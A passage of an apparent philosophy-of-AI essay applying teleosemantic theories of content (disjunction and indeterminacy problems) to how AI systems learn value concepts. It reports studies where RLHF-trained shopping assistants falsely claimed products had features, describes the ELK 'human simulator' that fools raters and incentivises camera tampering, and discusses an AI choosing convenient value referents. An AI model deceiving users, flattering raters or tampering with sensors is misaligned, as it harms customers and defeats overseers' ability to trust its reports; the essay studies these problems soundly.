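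Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested 30 pairs drawn from six models in four families. They carried probes from one model to another using only a rotation fitted on 600 neutral sentences. On several tasks about properties of the input, such as whether a request was unsafe, the carried probes kept 94–99.5% of their above-chance performance. The probes were worse at predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, partly because the models gave in to users on different questions.

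More flexible maps matched the neutral sentences better than the rotation did, but they carried the probes over less well because they distorted the directions that the probes relied on. The same problem could affect any method that matches whole models, including de Blanc's, because the map with the best overall fit may not be the best one for the concept that matters.

Common similarity scores can overstate how much networks converge on the same representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that these scores rise as networks get wider and deeper, even if their representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling which items were paired and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still represented the same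 items as close neighbors, but not at similar distances.

The tools researchers use to find concepts add their own uncertainty. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same network from different random starting points. In one case, with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more overlap among 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another autoencoder. The unstable features mattered less to the network's predictions, and together they covered much the same region of its activations each time. Both studies compared autoencoders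 trained on the same layer of the same network, so if a "health" feature disappears between runs, the autoencoder may only have divided the same region differently.

Moral concepts have had less attention. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six kinds of moral content: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The probes' directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Matched non-moral concepts averaged 0.013. The arrangement was similar in three models of different sizes and designs, but all three came from one laboratory and had comparable training data, and each probe was trained on only 32 pairs of sentences.

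All of these language models learned from human writing, so we would expect them to represent the distinctions that people draw in words. None of them replaced its basic picture of the world the way physicians replaced the humours. The experiments show that value-like concepts can survive changes of architecture, size and training, but not what would happen if an AI developed a physics or psychology that no human had written about.

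Further training of the same network is closer to what happens when an AI revises its model. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes were fitted to a network partway through training, and their accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. A rotation corrected about half of the drift, and a more general linear map made the probes work again. The network still stored the information, but anyone who kept using the old probes without correction would have learned almost nothing about it.

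Finished models and their successors can be much more stable. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect unsafe requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to two retrained successors of each. The direction separating unsafe from safe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but on the main test set the probability that a probe would rank a random unsafe request above a random safe one changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

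On a separate set of requests, the probes also flagged 29–42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. They had partly learned to detect whether a request sounds harmful, rather than whether it is, and reusing them on a new model carries that mistake over too.

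## Telling the valued thing from its imitations: the disjunction problem

Requests that sound harmful usually are harmful, and Tsatsos's probes partly learned to detect harmful-sounding requests instead of harmful ones. Theories of what thoughts are about face a similar difficulty. They must explain why a thought isn't also about things that look like its right cause or often accompany it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this objection to causal theories in 1984, and philosophers now call it the disjunction problem.

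### Cats, crumpled paper and reminders

Mistaking crumpled paper for a cat is an example of the disjunction problem. Under the crude causal theory, thoughts of cats have the content "cat or crumpled paper", which is a disjunction, or either-or condition. Anything else that someone mistook for a cat would also become part of that content.

Thoughts about absent things raise the problem even when nobody makes a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mick talks about his childhood dog, which reminds Scott of his own childhood cat. Scott hasn't mistaken anything for a cat, but talk of a dog caused his thought, so on the crude theory his cat-thoughts are about cats or talk of dogs.

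One repair is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, such as daylight and a clear view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives Fodor's objection. Suppose that in good light only dogs cause a certain thought, and that it means "dog" there. In bad light both dogs and foxes cause it, so why doesn't it mean "dog or fox" then? Replying that people make fewer mistakes in good light would be circular, since the theory has to explain what a mistake is. Millikan avoids this objection because she defines normal conditions by past success, whether or not the light was good.

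Fodor's own solution treats some causes as more basic than others. Foxes cause thoughts of dogs only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs didn't cause those thoughts, foxes wouldn't either, but dogs would still cause them if foxes didn't. On this theory, known as asymmetric dependence, a thought is about dogs if:

1. it is a law that dogs cause it;
2. anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round;
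3. this dependence holds at each moment, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The last condition deals with cases like that of Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivating is not a thought about food.

Asymmetric dependence works well for foxes and reminders, but less well for imitations. People once could not distinguish jadeite from nephrite and called both jade. If either had stopped causing thoughts of jade, the other would have stopped too, so neither was the more basic cause. Appearances are a harder case. Suppose dogs caused thoughts of dogs through a single look. If dogs came to look different, they would stop causing the thoughts, but anything with the old look would still cause them, so by Fodor's test the thoughts would be about the look. Real dogs have many looks and sounds, but then there may be no basic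 cause at all. Critics also doubt that foxes' causing the thought would depend on dogs' causing it unless the thought already meant "dog".

### How a function removes the false disjunct

A rabbit might have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze, so that the dog is less likely to notice it. Rabbits with these neurons would survive more often, and the neurons would spread. A stuffed dog would also make the neurons fire, but freezing in front of one does not help a rabbit survive. Stuffed dogs therefore don't help explain why the neurons spread, so a teleosemanticist can say that the neurons represent "dog" rather than "dog or stuffed dog".

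Reminders are excluded for the same reason. The content of Scott's thought depends on what made such thoughts useful in the past, not on what prompted this one.

But the rabbits could detect dogs only by their appearance, so every time the neurons saved a rabbit, something that looked like a dog was in front of it. Fodor therefore asks why the neurons represent dogs and not things that look like dogs. Appealing to the neurons' function easily rules out stray causes, but it is much harder to rule out an appearance that was present at every success.

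### The bacteria and the bar magnet

Dretske discussed a simpler case of this kind in 1986. Some ocean bacteria need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which pull them toward magnetic north. The field slopes downward, so this takes them into the oxygen-free sediment on the ocean floor. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upward into oxygenated water, which kills them.

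Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the magnetosomes have the function of indicating. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, the magnet makes them indicate the wrong direction. But they also seem to have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, since that is how they guided earlier bacteria to safety. The bar magnet changes the local field and the magnetosomes line up with it correctly, so on this description the bacteria misrepresent nothing, even though they die.

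The problem of distal content is to explain why a representation is about the farther of two such conditions. It also arises for people. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object, not the light it reflects, or they wouldn't try to sit on it. Extra senses do not solve the problem, because if the bacteria could also find the sediment by its darkness, their inner state might represent "magnetic north or reduced light".

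Dretske's solution was to require learning. An animal might recognize a predator first by its shape, then by its smell and later by the alarm of other animals. If it can learn any number of new ways to detect the predator, there is no fixed list of nearer signs. Dretske argued that the representation's function must therefore be to indicate the predator rather than any disjunction of those signs.

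Barry Loewer objected in 1987 that an animal stops learning when it dies, so some disjunction of signs fits everything it ever learned. Dretske could add the signs the animal might have learned, but Loewer was unsure this would work. The learning requirement also seems to imply that representations from innate senses can never be wrong. Dretske later stopped requiring learning for all content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still disagree about whether learning could solve the disjunction problem.

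Millikan looks instead at what the representation did for its consumer. Following a magnetic field helped earlier bacteria only when it took them away from oxygen. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* therefore take the representation to mean roughly that this way leads away from the poisonous oxygen. When the bar magnet pulls the bacteria upward, toward oxygen, the representation is false.

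One could doubt this answer because the past successes also required the magnetic field, without which the magnetosomes would not have pointed anywhere useful. Millikan could reply with the same requirement that keeps the dancer's earlier visit out of the content of a bee's dance. Once we know that a bacterium moved toward oxygen-free water, we can explain its survival without mentioning magnetism. The field explains only why the magnetosomes pointed the right way.

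Neander keeps the causes and adds a condition about means and ends. A representation R in a sensory system S is about C, and not about a nearer cause Prox-C, if:

1. selection favored S for producing R in response to C;
2. if selection also favored S for producing R in response to Prox-C, it did so because this was a means to producing R in response to C, and not the other way round.

The visual system responds to chairs by responding to reflected light, but it does not respond to light by responding to chairs, so a person sees the chair rather than the light.

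If the condition applies to anything as simple as a bacterium, it gives a different answer from Millikan's. Sediment without oxygen does not cause the magnetosomes to turn, so it fails the first clause. The Earth's magnetic field does turn them, and the bacteria respond to it by responding to the field immediately around them, so their state would be about the Earth's field. The bar magnet would still mislead them, but about which way north is, not about oxygen.

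Some critics, including Price and Artiga, question whether the second clause is consistent with the rest of Neander's theory. Schulte argues that it is consistent but gives the wrong content in some cases, perhaps including smell.

### Being well and seeming well

People say "she is well" about someone who has a healthy color and walks briskly. They rarely have anything else to go on, so nearly everyone they call well seems well, whether or not the judgment is true. On the crude causal theory, "well" would therefore mean "well or seemingly well", and a person fooled by makeup or feigned cheerfulness would not be mistaken in calling someone well.

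Millikan's approach and Neander's agree here because health causes its own signs, whereas the sediment does not cause the magnetic field. People respond to someone's health by responding to color and gait, so Neander's means-end condition favors health. This use stretches the condition, which covers sensory representations and not judgments. Millikan's test is whether the people who acted on the judgment succeeded.

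The invented medical records from the humoral example show that the extra disjunct does little to explain success. All 100 patients met the condition "well or seeming so", and 82 managed the work. Of the 90 who were well, 81 managed it, so including the ten who only seemed well adds one success. Because every patient met the wider condition, it cannot explain why some judgments worked out and others did not.

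A person who fakes an illness may benefit from the word "ill" too, by getting rest and sympathy. But fakers depend on carers believing them, much as predatory fireflies that mimic mating signals depend on their prey responding to real ones. If most complaints were fake, carers would have little reason to go on responding.

For some value terms, the appearance may be part of the content. People may have called a family respectable mainly to predict how the neighbors would treat it, and that prediction would have worked equally well for families who only kept up appearances. A teleosemanticist therefore has to look at what each concept did for the people who used it, and cannot assume that the term refers to whatever lies behind the appearance.

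### Learning from a rater

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to produce answers people rate more highly.

Suppose developers want a model to give advice that makes people healthier, and they train it on scores from human raters. If the raters are good judges, the advice that convinces them is also the advice that works, so the two properties are co-extensive in training (they always occur together). The model would get the same scores whether it learned to give advice that works or advice that convinces raters.

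The history of "health" included cases where someone looked healthy but wasn't. A sick man who looked well went back to work and collapsed, and the people who had relied on the judgment that he was healthy suffered the consequences. However, a rater who rewards harmful advice because it is convincing may never find out what happened to the person who followed it. The harmful advice earns the same reward as good advice, so training doesn't make the model less likely to produce it.

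Fodor made a similar argument about human learners. Suppose a student learns "dog" from a teacher who shows only dogs, and after the lessons mistakes a fox for a dog. If the fox had appeared on the last day of lessons, the student would have called it a dog then too, so perhaps the student learned "dog or fox". Replying that the teacher meant dogs relies on the content of the teacher's thoughts, which the theory was meant to explain.

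Engineers can appeal to their intentions, since they aren't trying to explain content. But the model learns from the ratings, not from those intentions. Loewer's objection applies here too. When training stops, raters have checked answers in only a limited number of ways, and "passes those checks" fits the ratings at least as well as "is good advice".

### The two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a version of this problem in which the AI knows more than its raters. The AI operates a vault that protects a diamond, and it includes a predictor that forecasts what the vault's camera would show under a possible plan. The raters watch the forecast and judge whether the diamond looks safe. Some plans are too complicated for them to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to represent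 the fake or the tampering in some way to forecast the picture, but the picture does not reveal either.

The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal state. They train it on simple cases, where people can be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

Two different reporters could do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that answer.

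Let z be the predictor's internal state and v the video together with the plan. The translator outputs T(z), and the simulator outputs H(v), which is also the label people gave in training. If people labeled every training case correctly, T(z) = H(v) in all of them, so both reporters have the same training error. If people sometimes made mistakes, the simulator copies them and gets the lower error. After training, a plan that fools people gets a "no" from the translator and a "yes" from the simulator. An AI that chose its plans using the simulator's answers would have an incentive to tamper with the camera.

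More cameras would make tampering harder, but they have the same weakness as extra senses in the bacteria. The simulator could learn to report what people would conclude from all the cameras together. Christiano and colleagues also think it would be dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than a powerful AI can find plans that fool them.

The same reporters could answer questions about value, such as whether a patient is well. The translator would answer from what the AI represents about the patient's body, and the simulator would predict a doctor's opinion. The history of the human concept determines which answer is correct. People's judgments of health were useful because of the state of the patient's body, so the question is about the body. If the patient only seems well, the simulator's "yes" is false, even if every doctor would agree with it. Because the referent of "well" does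 not depend on the reporter, a defender of the simulator could not claim that it just interprets the word differently.

However, this history does not affect the reporter's training error. Someone who accepted every step of the teleosemantic argument would have the same labels as before, and both reporters would still fit them. (Whether training could give the reporter's own states a function is a separate question.)

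When the data fit both reporters, the result depends on which one the network learns more easily. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence that networks tend to learn simpler rules first, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels can correct some of its errors. This gives some hope for the translator, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening. But if raters err systematically, for example by preferring answers that agree with them, copying the error is also a simple rule, and it fits the ratings better.

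### When approval and success separate

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models as shopping assistants. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, and its comparisons of the assistant's answers provided 10,000 training examples for each task. The researchers also scored the customer's actual outcome. A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1.

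When the simulated customer gave its rating straight after the conversation, training raised the ratings but lowered the true score. For a version of Llama-2, the average true score ended below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant claimed that two of the televisions had it when none did.

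A later paper tested models from this project to see whether they had lost track of the facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each, in which the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or did not mention it. For Llama-3-8b, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature in the following share of cases:

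| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The feature is not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also used the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers to estimate what it believed. They concluded that RLHF had left the model's beliefs about the facts mostly intact but had made it less committed to reporting them. If so, the model could still represent whether a television had 8K resolution, but what it told customers depended more on what would please them. The evidence about its beliefs is indirect because it comes from another kind of answer by the same model.

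Liang and colleagues also tested delayed ratings in the *RLHS* experiments. A language model simulated the purchase and its outcome, and the simulated customer rated the assistant after learning some or all of what it had bought. Training on these ratings raised both the ratings and the true score, which ended above zero. In a study with human participants, assistants trained this way also left people better off and more satisfied than assistants trained on immediate ratings did.

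This method makes training more like the history that gave "health" its referent, because what happens to the customer now affects the reward. But the method is limited to outcomes that the rater can recognize. A customer can find out whether a television has 8K resolution. If a plan replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, however, the rater will not discover the theft by checking the vault later, and will approve of the plan again.

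Harris and colleagues left the ratings unreliable and told the model how unreliable they were. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether it was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the simulated rater was. In one version of the training, a label in the prompt described the rater's suggestibility. They then tested the model with a label it had never seen in training, for a rater who was not suggestible at all.

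Models trained without labels accepted 47.9% of the wrong answers. The untrained model had accepted 47.4%, so training on these rewards neither created the habit nor removed it. Accurate labels lowered the rate to 21.6% on average, while shuffled labels left it at 47.6%. In six of the nine runs with accurate labels, the model learned to use them, and in the other three it went on agreeing with users. Making accurate labels also required knowing exactly how suggestible each rater was. The researchers had set that number themselves, but developers who use human raters would have to estimate it.

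## Which of several functions counts: the indeterminacy objection

A teleosemanticist can easily exclude stuffed dogs from the content of a rabbit's representation, because freezing in front of one never helped a rabbit. Choosing the content is harder when several conditions did help. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem and usually illustrate it with a frog. According to Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* (2020), it is a main reason naturalistic theories of content have looked doomed.

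A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move across its field of vision. In the wild many of these are flies, so the frog gets fed. Some state of its brain connects the sight to the snap, and that state might represent something small, dark and moving, or a fly, or food. When the frog snaps at a pellet fired past it, it makes a mistake if the state represents food, but not if the state represents something small, dark and moving.

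### Co-extensive properties and chains of effects

Fodor raised one version of the objection in 1990. Suppose that the flies in a frog's habitat are exactly the small, dark, moving things there. Snapping at flies then helps the frog just as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so Fodor concludes that natural selection cannot favor one over the other. A biologist may call the mechanism that triggers the snapping a fly detector or a detector of small, dark, moving things, but if its content depends on which description someone picks, nobody has explained that content in natural terms.

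The standard reply is that "selected for" is a causal notion, which is why hearts have the function of pumping and not of thumping. Suppose that all the flies near the frog's pond, and nothing else there, carried a harmless bacterium. The bacterium neither triggered the frog's tongue nor fed the frog, so the mechanism would not have the function of detecting it.

Fodor answered that for some pairs of properties, such as having three sides and having three angles, nothing could have one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that if two properties have the same causal powers, they may be one property under two descriptions, and a theory of reference need not distinguish them. If their causal powers differ, as those of hearts and kidneys do, they can play different roles in a history of selection.

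Contrived properties are harder to exclude this way. Bergman considers the condition "an insect before a certain future date, or a pellet after it", where the pellet would benefit the frog by prompting a researcher to feed it. Every past success fits this condition as well as it fits "an insect". Bergman thinks teleosemanticists may rely on a distinction between natural and contrived similarities, since philosophers need one for many other purposes. That seems fair for people, who group things in roughly similar ways. An AI with an unfamiliar ontology might find other groupings natural, and the same past successes could then lead it to a different referent.

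Neander's version of the problem does not depend on co-extensive properties. Suppose natural selection favors a gene that changes the shape of an antelope's hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The new shape has a series of effects:

1. The antelopes take up more oxygen.
2. They can therefore move to higher ground.
3. There they find richer pasture in summer.
4. They become better nourished, resist disease and escape predators more easily, and attract more mates.
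5. They survive and reproduce more often.

Each of these effects helped to bring about the next and, unlike thumping, helped the gene spread. Selection therefore favored the gene for all of them.

The frog's mechanism has a similar history. It responded to small, dark, moving things, so the frog could catch them, and eating them helped it reproduce. The fly's appearance and its food value were both causes of this success. Pointing out that "selected for" is a causal notion therefore rules out the bacterium, but does not settle whether the mechanism was selected for responding to specks or to food. The problem would remain even if half the dark specks in the pond were inedible.

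### From dark specks to frog food

Bergman explains in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (2021) that the candidates form an order. The frog tracks dark specks in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. Neander calls the candidates near the senses "low" and those near the benefit "high".

The philosopher Manolo Martínez describes a tradeoff between how often a representation is true and how valuable it is when true. Suppose a frog snaps 100 times, at 70 flies and 30 drifting seeds. If its brain state represents a small, dark, moving thing (low content), the state is true all 100 times, but each true state brings only 0.7 of a meal on average. If it represents food (high content), it is true only 70 times, but each true state brings a whole meal.

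Millikan holds that the frog's signal represents food. The signal's consumer is the frog's prey-catching system, which fed earlier frogs only when there was food where they snapped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that identifying the consumer doesn't by itself settle what the signal represents, since one could also say that the system's function is to turn the frog toward dark specks. Millikan's answer depends more on normal conditions than on the choice of consumer, because a speck that was not food never nourished a frog.

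But food alone was not always enough to keep a frog alive, because an infected fly or a nearby crow could have killed it. If the content includes every condition that had to hold, the frog represents something like "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby", and so on. Neander raises the same objection about the male hoverfly, which chases females. Only fertile females that lived long enough to lay eggs helped to pass on his ancestors' genes. So on Millikan's theory, he apparently misrepresents a female if a bat is about to eat her.

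Overly specific contents would also give value terms absurd meanings. When carers judged a patient healthy and sent him to work, their judgment led to his family being fed only if nobody robbed him on the way home. An AI that included this condition in the meaning of "healthy" would have to conclude that anyone robbed on the way home had not been healthy that morning. Bergman's exhaustion principle, which counts every specific and proximate normal condition as content, is especially vulnerable to this problem unless the concept has a narrow function.

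Millikan replies that a representation can be this specific only if its producer has the function of matching such specific conditions. The frog's visual system could have that function only if something reaching the eye carried information about infections and crows, and she thinks nothing does. By the same reasoning, a carer who examines a patient gets no information about robbers. But Martínez argues that producers generally can detect such conditions in the relevant sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also asks whether Millikan has departed from her original theory, since what the producer can detect now limits the content.

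Neander determines what a representation is about by looking at the system that produces it. A frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrition or the absence of infection, so selection cannot have favored them for responding to either. On this theory, the frog represents something small, dark and moving. Neander also finds it strange to say that a healthy frog is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet, since its visual system is working as it should. Frogs can still make mistakes, as when those with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

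Others look for something in between. Nicholas Agar combines the causes, so that the frog represents small, dark, moving food. Martínez prefers the natural kind that explains why these features occur together, which here is roughly the fly. Artiga reaches a similar result by combining this idea with Millikan's theory. Papineau's 2016 account limits the content to what lets the consumer perform its specific function, which he takes to be catching flying insects. Bergman asks why the function isn't catching non-poisonous flying insects, given that the frog has no other system for avoiding poison.

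The proposals disagree about actual cases. Suppose a pellet triggers the frog's brain state, and later a large, pale, edible grub triggers it because of some fault.

| Proposal | What the frog represents | Dark pellet | Pale grub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | True | False |
| Millikan | Frog food | False | True |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving food | False | False |
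| Martínez and Artiga | A fly | False | False |
| Papineau | A flying insect | False | False |

Carolyn Price hopes to prevent disagreement over which function counts by showing that every trait has a single correct function, and she proposes several principles for finding it. Berent Enç agrees that teleosemantics needs determinate functions, but he argues that it is hard to derive them from Price's principles.

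### Living with several contents

Daniel Dennett sees nothing wrong with leaving the frog's content indeterminate. In 1998 Papineau similarly held that animals without beliefs and desires are too simple to have definite contents, but he had abandoned this view by 2016.

Bergman defends indeterminacy at more length. Philosophers who try to solve the problem disagree about what the right answer for the frog would be, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that no single answer is right. The disagreement has limits, since nobody thinks the frog represents distant helicopters. In Bergman's later paper, each candidate is a separate norm, and a brain state can satisfy some of these norms and violate others. A frog that snaps at a pellet is then right in one respect and wrong in another.

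People's beliefs seem more definite than this, and Bergman explains the difference by their role in reasoning. Someone can learn new signs that there is a fly in the kitchen, and might respond by swatting it, opening a window or covering the fruit. The belief isn't tied to any one sign or action. As with the umbrella in the closet, all the belief's uses require it to be true.

Learning is important to this argument. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore dark specks after the pop of an air gun. If its brain state still represented small, dark, moving things, the frog would now fail to represent something that was there. But the frog has become better at finding food, so it is more natural to say that the state represented flies or food all along.

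"Health" resembles the kitchen belief more than the frog's brain state, because doctors keep learning new signs of health and people use the concept in many decisions. But Bergman's argument requires a single condition behind all these uses, and value terms may not have one. The argument also covers only descriptive content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* confirms that philosophers have mostly discussed belief-like states rather than desire-like ones. Many value judgments are partly directive, so the argument does not guarantee that their content is determinate.

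An AI could still use a term that had several contents. If it were indeterminate whether "healthy" meant that a body performs well or that it can also repair itself, the AI could prefer treatments that achieve both and ask people when no treatment does. This policy is workable when the two candidates usually go together, but it would help less if one were what people care about and the other were reproductive success.

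### Would human values turn out to be about fitness?

Pietroski's kimu illustrate this worry. They climb a hill to see red, which keeps them away from their predators, the snorf. On Millikan's reading, the kimu are seeking safety from predators they may know nothing about. Perhaps people's values are also about benefits they have never thought of.

Price defends Millikan's reading on the grounds that it makes the kimu's behavior more reasonable, since avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. One could answer that people reasonably climb hills to watch the sunrise. The reading Price defends also makes it puzzling that a kimu would walk happily into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Bergman suggests that we expect content both to make sense of what a creature does and to match what the creature can tell apart, and these expectations conflict for the kimu.

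Even on Millikan's reading, the kimu's state is about the absence of snorf, not fitness, because that absence explains why climbing helped the kimu survive. If human value judgments have descriptive content of this kind, they are about particular things that benefited people, such as safe places and reliable partners. This rules out the most alarming conclusion, that value judgments are about fitness, but someone who loves sunsets might still really be tracking something other than sunsets.

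The indeterminacy objection arises again for directive content, because a desire's function is to produce effects, and those effects lead toward reproduction. The desire for food makes someone reach for it, eat it, absorb the nutrients and possibly have more children. Selection favored the desire because of all these effects. Papineau uses the idea of a specific function to single out one of them, the desire's own end.

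Papineau's rule gives a sensible result for a parent's wish that a child be safe and well. If the child grows up happy and never has children, the wish has not failed, even though the child doesn't pass on the parent's genes. So an AI that served the wish would have no reason to press the child to reproduce. But the rule favors the most immediate effect, and it isn't obvious why that should be the child's safety rather than, say, the parent's reaching out a hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is controversial whether the rule fully solves the indeterminacy problem.

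### Genes, culture and learning

Another reply is that genetic selection is the wrong history for explaining the functions of most human concepts. Children learn the word "love" from other people, and societies keep such words in use for their own reasons. If cultural selection or individual learning gives the word its function, that function may have little to do with genes.

This is partly right. A judgment such as "he loves her" differs from the feeling of love, which may well be an adaptation, much as the concept of pain differs from pain. People use the judgment to decide whom to trust, marry or leave in charge of a child, and its history includes what happened after those decisions.

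But we can choose from at least three histories, and they can give the word different referents. The versions below are simplified guesses, meant only to show how much the choice matters. Imagine a devoted adoptive father and a charming boyfriend who will disappear when his girlfriend falls ill.

| History that gives "love" its function | What "he loves her" would mean | The adoptive father | The boyfriend |
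|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic selection | He is disposed to care for her in ways that help to spread his genes | False | False |
| Cultural selection | His commitment to her is firm enough for others to rely on | True | False |
| Her own learning | He is a person whose company comforts her | True | True |

An AI that followed the genetic history would deny that the adoptive father loves his daughter, and few people would accept that. An AI that followed individual learning would approve of the boyfriend, and might also recommend a drug or a chatbot that was equally comforting.

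The function of "fair" is just as hard to determine. Suppose a village divides its grain and gives none to a paralyzed villager who will never be able to return a favor. If genetic selection favored judgments of fairness because they kept useful partners cooperating, this might not count as unfair. If the concept survived because a rule of equal shares kept the peace between families, it would count as unfair. If a child learned to call a division fair when nobody complained about it, the answer would depend on whether the villager protests.

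The reply is right that learning sets a nearer function than genetic selection does, but a nearer function is not always a better guide to what a value term refers to. On Papineau's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the content of a learned desire is the condition that rewarded the learner. That condition may be a pleasant feeling or other people's approval, and people do not usually think that love and fairness consist in these.

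Natural selection influenced what people find rewarding and how they learn. Like the baby's representation of his father's face, a learned concept may therefore owe its function to an inherited mechanism.

Cultural selection has a different weakness, since it can favor ideas that spread well without doing their users much good. If the word "love" now survived mainly because it sells films and greeting cards, a theorist who looked only at recent selection might have to conclude that its function had changed. Looking further back would avoid this, but the theorist would then have to explain why the search should stop at culture rather than continue to genes.

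A teleosemanticist could choose the history that explains why people keep using a word to make certain decisions. For "love", that favors reliable commitment. But the proposal is attractive partly because people like its answer, and an AI could not judge answers by whether people like them without already knowing what they value.

### When people reject what history selected

If researchers somehow settled the question and found that "fair" refers to divisions that keep useful partners cooperating, most people would still want the paralyzed villager to eat. An AI that had promised to be fair would have to choose between what "fair" refers to and what people would endorse once they knew the word's history.

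Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish several kinds of target for an AI. One is what people would prefer under ideal conditions, such as having full information. Another specifies values indirectly, for example as whatever a concept like "good" picks out. These two kinds of target can differ. Teleosemantics would be a way to determine what the concept picks out.

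There are good reasons to favor history over people's reflective opinion. If reflective opinion always decided, people could not all be mistaken, even when a bad theory had persuaded them. A society convinced that bleeding cures fevers would get an AI that bled its patients. A clever AI could also influence people's reflection by choosing which arguments they hear and in what order, but it cannot change what made a concept useful a thousand years ago. And people who reflect carefully still disagree, so someone has to choose a procedure for combining their views.

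The case for reflection draws on evolutionary debunking arguments, which use the origins of people's values to cast doubt on them. In Dale and Saad's example, inspired by Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you have lost your justification for it. Debunkers say the same of values that natural selection produced without regard to moral truth. Some, including Street and Joyce, target all moral values, while others target particular ones, such as the belief that members of other species matter less.

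A teleosemanticist can reply that the comparison fails. The pill has nothing to do with what "baobab" refers to, but if history determines what "fair" refers to, then people's judgments of fairness were connected to their subject from the start. This answers the charge that the judgments could be true only by luck, but it makes them true of something people may not care about. Someone who learns that fairness is a matter of keeping useful partners can accept the finding and decide to care about something else.

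Debunkers and teleosemanticists can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. Dale and Saad imagine that humans are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation available to their ancestors. A debunker would treat this origin as a reason to stop excluding digital minds, but a teleosemanticist might use it to help explain what "person" or "fair" refers to, and the exclusion could then become part of the words' meaning. An AI that always deferred to selected content would build some old human prejudices into its definitions of these words.

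It seems better to treat history as evidence that people should consider when they reflect. Dale and Saad describe a view on which moral facts are whatever fully informed reflection would settle on. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but such reflection would lead them to drop this belief because of how it evolved. On that view, learning how the belief evolved is evidence that it is false. History can also strengthen a judgment. If people learned that judgments of health were useful because of the condition of the patient's body, whatever the patient's complexion, they would probably want an AI to look after the body.

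An AI that revises its values whenever it meets a persuasive argument about their origins could be dangerous. Dale and Saad recommend that AIs err toward updating too little. Responding correctly to a debunking argument will not make an otherwise dangerous AI safe, but responding badly could make a safe AI dangerous. Dale and Saad compare civilization to a child with a long life ahead, who can make many mistakes as long as none of them destroys the child's future.

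The same caution should apply to an AI that reasons from a concept's history to a surprising referent, since this is also an argument from origins to a change in values. Indeterminacy increases the risk. Dale and Saad warn that an AI with some freedom in how it updates its values might use that freedom to choose the values it prefers. If genes, culture and learning give "fair" three different referents, an AI could pick the one that is easiest to satisfy and defend its choice with a respectable philosophical argument.

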